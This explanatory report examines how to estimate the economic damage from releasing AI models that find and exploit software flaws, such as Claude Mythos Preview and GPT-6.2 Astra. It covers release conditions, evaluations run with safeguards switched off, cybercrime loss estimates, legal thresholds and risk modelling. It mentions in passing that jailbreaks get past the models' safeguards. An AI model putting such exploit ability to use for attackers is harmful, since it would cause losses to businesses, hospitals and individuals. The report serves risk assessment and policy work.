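# Economic damage from releasing an AI model with strong hacking ability: how to estimate it and who would pay

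## AI models that find and exploit software flaws, and the choice to release or restrict them

An AI model that finds unknown software flaws and writes working attacks on them can help people defend computer systems or break into them. If its developer releases it widely, some attackers will cause losses they could not have caused without it, such as stolen money or a factory idle for a week. Defenders will also use it to prevent some losses. An estimate of the economic damage from a release has to count both the losses caused and the losses prevented, and then identify who would bear them.

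Insurers have priced hacking losses for years, and courts have long argued over who owes what for bad software. But hacking skill has become less scarce. A serious attack used to need one of a small number of experts, and by the spring of 2026 a model could do much of that expert's work overnight. That April, the AI company Anthropic decided not to offer such a model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public.

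### The life of one flaw

OpenBSD is a free operating system with a reputation for security, and many firewalls run on it. In 1998 its programmers added a feature that lets a machine report exactly which pieces of a transmission have arrived, so the sender doesn't have to resend them. A mistake in the new code meant that a message with values no ordinary sender would produce could crash the machine. A vulnerability is a mistake, like this one, that an outsider can use to harm a system or get into it.

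The AI model Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that nobody is known to have noticed for 27 years. It was a zero-day vulnerability, meaning a flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker knows of it or has a fix. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports that about a thousand runs of the model over OpenBSD's code cost less than $20,000 in total and also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be.

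Finding a flaw and using it are separate skills, as the research group Epoch AI notes in its review of the evidence on Mythos. An exploit is working code that uses a vulnerability to break into or damage a system. An exploit for the OpenBSD flaw could crash machines repeatedly, which might take down a company's network but would not give the attacker access to its files. Other flaws give an attacker complete control of the machine.

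Anthropic reported the flaw to OpenBSD's maintainers, who wrote a patch, a corrected version of the code. A patch protects only the machines whose owners install it. The patch gap is the time between a fix's release and its installation on most affected machines. During that time, anyone can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, so a flaw can be more dangerous in the month after its repair than in the decades when nobody knew about it. Given little more than the public reference number of a known flaw and the matching code change, Mythos Preview wrote working exploits with no human help. One of the harder ones took under a day and cost under $2,000. Carlini and colleagues estimated that the same job would take a skilled researcher days to weeks.

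Several parties have a stake when an AI model finds a software flaw. A software vendor, such as Microsoft, or an open-source maintainer has to repair it. Open-source maintainers look after code that anyone may use for free, often without being paid. Users, such as banks, hospitals and people with phones, install the patch or delay it. They are usually the first to suffer from an attack, whether it comes from a criminal seeking a ransom or a foreign state. An insurer may have promised to pay part of a user's loss. The AI developer is a new party. Its choice of who may use the model changes how many people are able to attack, even though it did not write the flawed code and need not intend any attack.

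### Four release conditions

That choice comes in four forms, which differ mainly in how much the developer can still do afterwards.

| Release condition | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the files | Almost nothing; users can alter the model and run it without safeguards |
| Public access | Any customer of the developer's service | Block or reroute requests, watch for misuse, close accounts, switch the model off |
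| Trusted access | Organisations that the developer has vetted, usually defenders | All of the above, and choose the users in the first place |
| Internal use only | The developer's own staff | Everything, unless somebody steals the model or it gets out by accident |

The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them has the model. Releasing the weights is the only step on the list that a developer cannot undo. With the other three, the model stays on computers that the developer controls or rents, and customers send it requests.

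Public access relies on safeguards that can stop a dangerous request only if they detect it. A jailbreak is a way of getting past these safeguards. If a reliable one circulates, attackers can get closer to what open weights would give them, although the developer can still repair the safeguard or withdraw the service. Under trusted access, the developer loosens the safeguards because vetted defenders often need the help they would block, and relies instead on knowing who the users are.

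A developer can also release the same model with strict safeguards for the public and looser ones for a few vetted users, as Anthropic has done since June 2026.

### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of 7 April, reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, with at least one in each of the major operating systems and web browsers. Through the project, Anthropic gave access to the model to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised to donate $4 million to open-source security groups and to give participants usage credits worth as much as $100 million.

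Mythos Preview improved more at exploiting software flaws than at finding them. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding flaws but almost never managed to exploit them. When Carlini and colleagues had it attack known flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The test setup left out some of the browser's other defences, so these exploits can't be counted as 181 ways into a real user's computer. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for a serious exploit in the evening and had one by morning. The company had not trained the model specifically to find or exploit flaws; the ability came with general gains in coding and reasoning.

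Outsiders could check little of this in April because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic could not responsibly describe them. Anthropic had contractors review 198 of the model's reports by hand, and they gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases. Independent tests then supported Anthropic's account. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and judged Mythos Preview a major advance in exploit development. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran it against a simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to complete the attack, which it did in three of ten attempts.

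Anthropic restricted the model mostly to gain time. It expected other developers, some of them less careful, to reach the same level before long, and it wanted the most important software repaired first. It also wanted time to build safeguards that would let it sell models of this class to everyone. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, say that one of the main motives was the model's skill at writing exploits, since it could combine small footholds into a complete attack. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, as they did from earlier automated testing tools, but concede that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if developers release such models carelessly.

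An obvious objection to the restriction is that every defender should have had the model. Anthropic, a private company, chose the fifty-odd organisations that got it, and defenders such as regional hospitals and small software firms went without. Part of the answer is that the partners repair software everyone uses, so a hospital gets the fixes with its next update. Carlini and colleagues add that defenders without access could already find many serious flaws with Opus 4.6, which was on general sale. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, supported Anthropic's decision the same day in the commentary *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

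The answer is good for widely shared software. It is weaker for the hospital's own booking system, or for an old program whose maker has gone out of business, because no Glasswing partner has any reason to look for flaws there. It also depends on the length of the head start, which was short. Within about a month, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found it at a similar level to Claude Mythos, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

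Open-weight models trail further behind. AISI found in mid-2026 that the leading ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. If the more recent lag holds, counted from April, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. That is an extrapolation, and AISI warned that its measurement does not predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps. In the summer, a joint British and American test found that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, was still behind the leading American closed models.

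### From June to December 2026

On 9 June Anthropic began selling a Mythos-class model to the public. Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 is available to everyone, but the service sends requests on sensitive cybersecurity topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to Glasswing partners.

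Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could have access to either model. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the letter unprecedented. Fortune (2026) reported that the requirement covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. Anthropic decided it could comply only by switching both models off for all users, and did so the same day. The government did not publish the letter. According to Anthropic, as cited in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, officials were worried about reported jailbreaks of the models' safeguards.

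The department then allowed release to specific trusted partners, so for part of June the government had the final say on who counted as trusted. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review of the security concerns, according to Miller (2026) in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The order showed the practical difference between public access and open weights. Anthropic could withdraw a model from all its customers in an evening, but no order could have recalled weights already published on the internet.

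Anthropic has kept this two-track arrangement. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports the same split in September, with Fable 5.1 for the public and Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners. Fable 5.2 has since followed. In October Anthropic expanded its verification programme for security professionals to three tiers of access and moved the Glasswing members into one of them. OpenAI also runs a programme for vetted defenders, called Trusted Access for Cyber, and puts safeguards on what it offers the public.

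Under OpenAI's safety rules, "Critical" is the rating for the most dangerous cyber ability. A model meets the threshold if it can produce working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating when it launched the model in November.

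The best outside evidence for the rating came on 1 December, in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It describes a simulated company network with much stronger security than the one Mythos Preview had beaten in April, and with no deliberately planted way in. The institute had spent five months on the network and expected it to last. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

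AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards, so the result is closer to what attackers could do if the safeguards failed or somebody published the weights than to what a member of the public could do with the model. Nobody was defending the network during the test, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. A real company with an alert security team would be harder to break into, but the test does not measure how much harder.

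Real attackers, meanwhile, seem to be working with weaker tools. In early November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a coming surge in incidents. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, noted that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month, but experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers were using cheap open models or illegally resold access, and none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. This evidence suggests that the damage up to late November came from old flaws and neglected patches. It gives little indication of what the same people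 would do with a model like GPT-6.2 Astra and no safeguards.

If attackers got a model that can find and exploit software flaws, how large would the loss be, and who would bear it? It could fall on the users whose systems stopped, the vendors who wrote the flawed code, insurers, taxpayers, or the model's developer, if a court found the release careless.

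## What counts as economic damage from a cyberattack

Suppose criminals break into a factory that makes car parts and encrypt its files. The owner pays a ransom of $1 million and spends $3 million on consultants and new machines. The factory stands idle for a week and loses $6 million in earnings. Rival suppliers take over some of its orders and earn an extra $4 million. A carmaker waiting for the parts loses $1 million. Months later, an insurer pays the factory $3 million.

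One could accurately put the damage at $3 million, $4 million, $6 million or $11 million, depending on which components of the loss one includes. The last column of the table shows which components went into the worldwide estimate in *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a paper by researchers at the AI policy institute GovAI.

| Component | In the factory example | Loss to society | In GovAI's estimate |
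|---|---|---|---|
| Money stolen or extorted | $1 million | None; the criminal has it | Yes |
| Response and repair | $3 million | $3 million | Yes |
| Lost output | $6 million | $2 million, after the rivals' gains | No, apart from some staff time |
| Knock-on losses to other firms | $1 million | $1 million | No |
| Defence spending | Paid before the attack | All of it | Yes |
| Stolen intellectual property | None | Hard to value; a competitor may gain | No |
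| Harm to reputation | Unknown | Small if customers switch to a rival | No |

### Transfers, losses to society and insured losses

Economic loss is the total cost of an event to everyone it hurts. In the factory case it is $11 million, made up of the ransom, the repairs, the lost earnings and the carmaker's loss. Insured loss is the part that insurers pay, here $3 million. Their payment moves that part of the loss from the factory to the insurer but doesn't change the total.

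A ransom is a transfer that leaves the factory $1 million poorer and the criminal $1 million richer. Idling the factory is a loss to society because nobody gets the parts it would have made. The attack cost society $6 million, made up of the repairs, the output that no rival replaced and the carmaker's loss.

Most estimates count stolen money as damage, even though the thief gains it. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure what victims lose, and few people would want to subtract the thief's gain. The choice matters for scams, where the stolen money is nearly the whole loss, but makes little difference for an attack that stops many businesses at once. In a 2019 scenario from the insurance market Lloyd's, ransomware spreads through 250,000 companies and causes $59 billion in direct losses, of which only $1 billion is extortion and $50 billion is lost productivity and consumption.

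Lost earnings are also partly a transfer, though a firm's own accounts won't show it. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), GovAI's study of attacks that spread by themselves, discusses this. When a firm is attacked, its customers may buy from a competitor or delay their purchases. After a 2017 attack cut off the mail at the German company Beiersdorf, €35 million of its sales moved from one quarter to the next. Adding up the losses victims report therefore tends to overstate the loss to society. Repair costs don't cause the same overstatement, because the time and equipment are used up no matter who pays.

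Spending on cyber defence is a real cost of cybercrime, even though the money doesn't go to attackers. Firms buy security software and hire security staff because attacks exist. But a damage total that includes this spending can rise in a year when firms spend heavily and suffer few break-ins. After the release of a dangerous model, some of the extra cost would probably be defence spending.

### How GovAI reached $500 billion a year

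Lukosiute and colleagues first reviewed 27 estimates of cybercrime losses, 20 of which they had worked out from other people's data, but did not average them. Published totals ranged from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions, and some measured something other than actual losses. In 2018 the research organisation RAND published three models with totals of $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. The first two added up what attackers could destroy, without accounting for how likely an attack was. The second also treated every asset, even a cornfield, as exposed to attack, as RAND's researchers acknowledged.

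Estimates from the security industry have a different weakness, because companies that sell protection benefit from publicizing high numbers. Braue (2025), in *Cybercrime To Cost The World $12.2 Trillion Annually By 2031*, cites an estimate of $10.5 trillion for 2025 from the firm Cybersecurity Ventures. That is about 21 times GovAI's total.

For their own total, Lukosiute and colleagues used two surveys and a set of market figures. A survey of a random sample reaches victims who never complained to the police. The business part starts from a British government survey of 2,180 firms in 2025. Some 43% had noticed a breach or attack in the past year, and 16% of those had suffered harm such as stolen money or lost files. Their worst incident cost them £8,260 on average. Spread over all firms, harmed or not, this comes to about $726 each. Lukosiute and colleagues multiplied it by 3 to allow for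 the year's other incidents, by Britain's 1.4 million employers, by 1.8 to add the public sector, and by 32 to get from the British economy to the world's:

$726 × 3 × 1.4 million × 1.8 × 32 ≈ $176 billion

The estimate of about $200 billion assumes that a firm's attacks over a year cost three times as much in total as its worst one. That multiplier is an acknowledged guess. Firms that noticed any attacks had about twenty a year. If only the worst one cost anything, the total would drop to about $60 billion, and if all twenty were equally bad, it would be nearly $1.2 trillion. The survey also got cost figures from fewer than 80 firms with 250 or more employees, so it could easily have missed rare, enormous losses.

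The estimate for individuals starts with a 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults. Six kinds of crime cost the average adult $49 a year, including $38 from bank and card fraud. The estimate adjusts the total for inflation, divides it by the share of all cybercrime that these six kinds make up, and scales the result to the US adult population and then to the world. The formula uses a share of 30%, which gives roughly $200 billion. But the table of assumptions lists 14%, the share found in the FBI's complaints for 2024, which would raise individual losses to about $440 billion and the grand total to about $740 billion.

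The last $100 billion is spending on cyber defence. Market researchers put worldwide cybersecurity spending in 2024 at between $155 billion and $244 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues took $200 billion as a midpoint and subtracted half, which they assumed paid for incident response they had already counted.

That makes $500 billion a year, and they put a 90% chance on the true figure being between $100 billion and $1 trillion. Using the corrected share would keep the total in that range. The range is wide, but figures in the tens of trillions are far above it.

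By the estimate's own breakdown, about $275 billion of the $500 billion is direct loss, mostly money that criminals gained. So transfers make up more than half of the baseline, which omits most of the lost output. The estimate also excludes stolen intellectual property, reputational harm, national security, victims' distress and the loss of trust in online services. Some of these could be very large. Victims of industrial espionage often can't tell what the thieves took or what it was worth.

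This baseline is also hard to apply to a model that finds and exploits software flaws, because much of the half lost by individuals is fraud. A fraudster can talk a pensioner into a fake investment without exploiting any software flaw. Lukosiute and colleagues included fraud partly because criminals commit it with personal data stolen in break-ins. A hacking model could increase that kind of fraud, but it has no obvious effect on the rest. A 20% rise in successful hacking would therefore not raise the $500 billion by 20%.

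### Why the FBI's total is so much smaller

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) adds up the losses that victims report to it. The total was $16.6 billion for 2024, about a thirtieth of GovAI's figure. For 2025, victims filed just over a million complaints and reported $20.877 billion in losses, according to SecurityWeek.

Most victims never complain to the centre, and most of those who do are American. A former head of the centre estimated that it heard from only 10 to 12% of American victims in 2016. Victims who do complain tend to report little beyond the money that left their account. In 2025 the centre received more than 3,600 ransomware complaints with total losses of $32.3 million, an average of less than $9,000 each. Security Point Break (2026) cites the FBI's explanation that many victims leave out the cost of downtime and repairs.

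Lukosiute and colleagues multiplied the FBI's 2024 figure by 10 to account for victims who didn't complain, and by 3.8, the ratio of the world's economy to America's. The result was $631 billion, which is more than their own estimate of total damage even though it covers only direct losses. They have low to moderate confidence in the $631 billion estimate. People who lose a great deal are probably more likely to complain, in which case a factor of 10 is too high. If the FBI heard about 90% of the losses, the worldwide figure would be only $70 billion. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, made a similar correction for the United States alone and estimated losses of $148.2 billion for 2025, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026).

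Little of the loss reported to the FBI involves breaking into computers. Fraud made up more than $17.7 billion of the 2025 total, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. IC3's list of crime types puts losses at $8.6 billion for investment scams and $435 million for data breaches. Some of that gap arises because the figures leave out downtime. A hacked company's losses are mostly lost output and repair costs, while a scam victim loses money, which is easy to report.

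Reported losses grew by 26% in 2025, before any company had announced a model like Mythos Preview. A release that added 20% to GovAI's baseline would do $100 billion of damage a year, but that increase would be hard to tell apart from an ordinary year's growth. Lukosiute and colleagues agree that yearly totals are too uncertain to show the effect of AI, even afterwards. They suggest watching for other signs, such as AI-written code in captured malware or talk of AI tools on criminal forums.

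### WannaCry and NotPetya

Estimates for a single attack vary as much as the yearly totals. In May 2017, WannaCry, a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to the next), encrypted files on about 230,000 machines within hours. NotPetya followed in June and wiped whole disks, mostly in Ukraine. Both used exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked that April. Halstead and Righetti think these two attacks may be the most economically damaging cyberattacks ever, and collected the estimates below.

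| Attack | Basis of the estimate | Total |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | Costs to English hospitals, scaled to the world | About $1 billion |
| WannaCry | Same cost per infected machine as NotPetya, as an upper limit | About $4 billion |
| WannaCry | The cyber insurance company Cyence | $4 billion or $8 billion |
| NotPetya | A Ukrainian minister's claim, scaled by countries' incomes | About $2.6 billion |
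| NotPetya | Losses of eight large firms and their customers | $9.1 billion |
| NotPetya | A former White House adviser | $10 billion |
| NotPetya | The eight-firm study with an allowance for Ukraine | About $17 billion |

Halstead and Righetti could find no published calculation behind the adviser's estimate or the Cyence figures, which news reports quote in two versions. The only academic study of NotPetya they found that explains its method is by Crosignani and colleagues (2023), who added up the losses reported by eight firms outside Ukraine, including Merck, FedEx and Maersk, and got $1.8 billion. Crosignani and colleagues then compared the profits of those firms' customers with those of similar companies that had no affected supplier, and estimated that the customers lost $7.3 billion.

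This could be too high, since some of the comparison companies may have gained the business that the customers lost. It could also be too low, because the study leaves out governments and all Ukrainian companies, and about three-quarters of the infections were in Ukraine. The $17 billion figure is adjusted for these omissions. The much lower $2.6 billion figure relies on the Ukrainian finance minister's claim that the attack cost his country 0.5% of its GDP. The head of Ukraine's cyber police called such calculations "rather arbitrary" at the time. Halstead and Righetti settle on roughly $10 billion, which seems reasonable as an order of magnitude.

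Dollar figures also understate the harm to Ukraine. The minister's estimate of 0.5% of GDP comes to about $560 million, which is a small part of any of the totals because incomes there were a tenth to a twentieth of those in the other affected countries. The same loss would have hurt a Ukrainian household much more than a German one.

WannaCry's cost is less certain. One study estimated the cost to English hospitals at £5.9 million, while a government estimate for the health service was £92 million. Assuming the attack hurt the world economy in proportion, these figures scale up to $4.4 billion and $68 billion worldwide. Halstead and Righetti prefer a different way of scaling up the lower figure, which gives about $1 billion, but they have little confidence in it and give a range of $1 billion to $4 billion. Their summary uses $1 billion, while a later table on how much worse the attack could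 have been starts from $2 billion, presumably as a middle value. For the attack as it happened, $1 billion is the figure to use, with the warning that the true cost could be four times as much.

The damage from older worms is even less well documented. At a single congressional hearing in 2003, estimates for the SoBig worm ranged from $500 million to $30 billion.

### The $1 billion test in California and New York

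Two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require leading AI developers to manage catastrophic risks from their models. Both use $1 billion in damage as one test of catastrophe. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to "damage to, or loss of, property" worth over $1 billion, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of several listed things.

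This is much narrower than economic loss. A theft of $2 billion in one raid would probably count, because money is property, and wiped computers probably would too. Earnings lost while a factory is idle are harder to include, and security spending doesn't count. According to another analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier draft covered damage to "rights in money or property" and set the threshold for harm to people at 100. The final wording looks narrower on money, although a court could still read "loss of property" broadly.

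NotPetya shows how much this could matter. Of the $9.1 billion in the eight-firm study, $7.3 billion is profit lost by customers, most of whom had no damaged machines of their own. The other $1.8 billion includes lost and delayed sales. Excluding those too, the property damage at the eight firms might be less than $1 billion. Damage to other victims could bring the total back above that threshold, since a Ukrainian official said the attack had damaged about 5% of the country's computers beyond repair. Still, it is odd that an attack costing around $10 billion is anywhere near the threshold. WannaCry, at $1 billion for everything, would probably fall short.

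The half of the test that concerns harm to people covers harm that dollar totals miss. *Tracking the unseen* (Doyle and Moschetta, 2026) describes how criminals used to avoid causing deaths, because deaths attract the police, and how attacks that shut down hospitals have since become common. GovAI's estimate assigns no dollar value to patient deaths in these attacks. Under SB 53, an attack that killed 60 patients could count as catastrophic even if the hospital lost very little property.

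*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes the RAISE Act as using the same thresholds as California's law, more than 50 people harmed or more than $1 billion in damage. It describes only California's law as requiring the harm to come from a single incident. The paper also warns against comparing GovAI's $500 billion directly with the statutory $1 billion, because the $500 billion is a year's total that includes defence spending, while the $1 billion is property damage from one event. It uses the $500 billion only as a rough guide to scale.

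AI companies have set very different limits for economic damage. Lukosiute and colleagues note that OpenAI's safety rules use "hundreds of billions" of dollars, while xAI uses $1 billion. Against a $500 billion baseline, $100 billion is a 20% increase and $1 billion is a 0.2% increase.

### Ten thousand losses of $100,000

Suppose 10,000 firms each lose $100,000 to attackers whose only connection is that they use the same released model. The total economic loss is $1 billion, about as much as WannaCry caused.

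Under SB 53, 10,000 attacks that each cause $100,000 in losses would almost certainly not count as a catastrophe, because each attack is a separate incident and falls far below the $1 billion limit. It would be hard to treat the model's release as a single incident that caused all the attacks, because the definition requires the incident to involve the model itself doing one of the things it lists, and it is the developer who publishes the model. Even if that argument succeeded, much of the loss would be idle time rather than property, and the total would be exactly $1 billion when the law requires more than that. In New York, the answer would depend on whether the wording of the act allows separate losses to be added together.

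For an estimate of yearly damage, however, the full $1 billion counts, because a firm loses just as much when it is attacked separately from the others. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers lists "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" as a risk they must assess, and Lukosiute and colleagues think this could cover a large increase in small attacks. That reading is plausible, though 10,000 simple break-ins might be large in scale without being sophisticated.

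The statutes' focus on single incidents does have a practical basis, because people notice single incidents. The 10,000 losses might go unnoticed. If all the firms were American and one in ten reported its full loss to the FBI, the FBI's yearly total of reported losses would rise by $100 million, or about half of one percent. The developer might see the pattern in its customers' requests, unless it has published the model's weights.

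## Building an estimate from the number of attacks, their success rate and the loss from each

The marginal damage of a release is the yearly loss from cyberattacks with the release minus the loss without it. Nobody can observe both, because the developer either releases the model or doesn't. An estimate has to build the missing figure from parts. For any one type of attack there are three:

yearly loss = attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × average loss from a success

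The result is expected annual damage, the average of possible yearly losses weighted by their probabilities. The marginal damage is the difference between this figure with the model and without it, summed over all types of attack.

Suppose criminals try to hack dental practices 1,000 times a year, one attempt in ten succeeds, and each success costs $100,000. An AI model could raise any of these three numbers, or all of them together.

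| | Attempts | Success rate | Loss per success | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 1,000 | 10% | $100,000 | $10 million |
| More attempts | 1,200 | 10% | $100,000 | $12 million |
| Higher success rate | 1,000 | 15% | $100,000 | $15 million |
| Larger losses | 1,000 | 10% | $130,000 | $13 million |
| All three | 1,200 | 15% | $130,000 | $23.4 million |

The three changes add $2 million, $5 million and $3 million when each is made alone, or $10 million in all. Made together, they add $13.4 million, because the extra attempts also succeed more often and each success causes a larger loss.

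Attackers make more attempts when an attack takes less skill or time. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort 17 organisations within a month. The success rate rises if the AI writes exploits that work more often, or malware that antivirus software misses. The loss per success rises if the AI helps the attacker find the most valuable files or target richer victims.

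Now suppose a second group of criminals runs phone scams that cost $30 million a year, and the model doesn't affect them. The scams are three-quarters of the original total but contribute nothing to the marginal damage. Estimating that damage therefore requires a breakdown of the total by type of attack, and good data on that are scarce.

### Why the success rate is a product

A serious break-in has several stages, and the attacker has to get through all of them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the research organisation SaferAI, breaks down a ransomware attack on a firm with 75 to 250 employees. These are its best guesses for criminals working without AI:

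| Stage | Chance of success, given success so far |
|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60% |
| Running malicious code | 50% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% |
| Finding the important machines | 85% |
| Spreading to them | 65% |
| Collecting sensitive files | 90% |
| Keeping control of the malware | 90% |
| Copying the files out | 85% |
| Encrypting the firm's systems | 80% |

Each stage of an attack has at least a 50% chance of success, but the chance of succeeding at every stage is only 6.4%, so about fifteen attacks in sixteen fail. The firm pays a ransom in roughly 30% of the successful attacks, so the criminals are paid in about one attempt in fifty.

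The product also shows where AI would help most. Raising the chance of running malicious code from 50% to 75% raises the whole attack's chance of success by half, to 9.6%. Making file collection certain to succeed raises it by only a ninth, because that stage already rarely fails.

The probability of passing each stage must be conditional, meaning it is measured only among attackers who passed all the earlier stages. Suppose half the gangs attempting a two-stage attack are experts who always pass both stages, and the other half would always fail both. Across all gangs, each stage has a 50% success rate. Multiplying these rates gives 25%, but half the attacks succeed. The correct rate for the second stage is 100%, because only the experts reach it.

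If an attacker has several independent ways past a stage, the chance that all of them fail is the product of their individual chances of failure. For example, if a fake email works 30% of the time and a software flaw works 40% of the time, both fail 42% of the time (70% × 60%), so an attacker who tries both gets in 58% of the time.

### From a benchmark score to a loss

AI developers test what their models can do, and their safety rules mostly refer to those abilities. Jackson and colleagues reviewed the rules for cyberattacks and found that many rest on benchmark scores or narrow scenarios and are only weakly tied to evidence. There is no obvious way to convert a score on a set of hacking puzzles into dollars of damage. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) propose six steps for doing so in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, and the ransomware study is part of their first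 full application of the method.

The SaferAI team first chose nine scenarios from hundreds of possible combinations of attacker, target and method. The nine range from phishing by an amateur to espionage by a leading state. The team then split each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. Multiplying the number of attackers by the attempts each makes gives the first term of the formula above.

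The next step is to estimate a baseline for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. For the ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues started with an estimated 700 affiliates, the groups that rent ransomware from its makers. They assumed that 200 were gangs of about ten people and that 80 of those targeted firms of the right size. About 32 of these would both steal and encrypt files, and about ten would get in through a flaw in internet-facing software.

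Estimates of how many attacks each gang attempts in a year were 150 based on staff time, 350 based on known successes, and 400 based on how often a gang needs income to stay together. The calculation uses 200, so ten gangs make 2,000 attempts a year, of which about 130 succeed.

The number of attempts is already very uncertain. There could plausibly be 1 to 40 gangs, each making 75 to 500 attempts a year, so the total could be anywhere from 75 to 20,000 attempts a year.

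The definition of an attempt also matters. One source that Murray and colleagues consulted reported 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, probably because it counted every malicious email or automated scan. Murray and colleagues count only the launch of an exploit against a particular victim. Either definition can give the right yearly loss if the success rate uses the same one. Multiplying 493 million attempts by a 6.4% success rate would give 32 million successful ransomware attacks a year.

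The fourth step is to pick an indicator of AI ability. The team used the benchmarks Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws that a model must detect, exploit or repair. They ranked the tasks in each by difficulty.

Experts then estimate the link between benchmark results and losses. For a given task, they answer questions such as "If this is the hardest task an AI model can reliably solve, how likely is a gang with full access to the model to get through this stage of the attack?" Nine of the 43 specialists the team approached took part. Each gave about 50 best guesses with ranges, discussed them with the others and then revised them. This took so long that the team did it only for the ransomware scenario. For the other eight, the team had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented cybersecurity specialists, and a human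 expert checked its answers for implausible values.

Finally, a computer simulation combines the estimates. It picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range and multiplies the values to get a loss, then repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how unsure the experts are about the average yearly loss, not how much losses would vary from year to year. Murray and colleagues warn that the method probably understates the total when rare, enormous losses matter.

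### What the nine scenarios showed

With the best AI models of autumn 2025, expected damage was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. Damage from amateur phishing rose the most in percentage terms, but Murray and colleagues otherwise found no clear relation between an attacker's skill and the size of the increase. No single factor explained the increase across scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts predicted that a gang's infrastructure and its fear of the police would limit how often it attacked, however good its AI was.

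In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms, AI appeared to reduce the damage. Part of the reduction could be real, if an unreliable tool slows down a skilled attacker. But part of it looks like a fault in the method, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which cut off the expensive upper end and lowered the average.

The simulated experts can be compared with human experts only in the ransomware scenario. Their probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied, and the increase in total damage estimated by the human experts was in some cases more than ten times as large. If the same bias affected the other eight scenarios, those results are too low.

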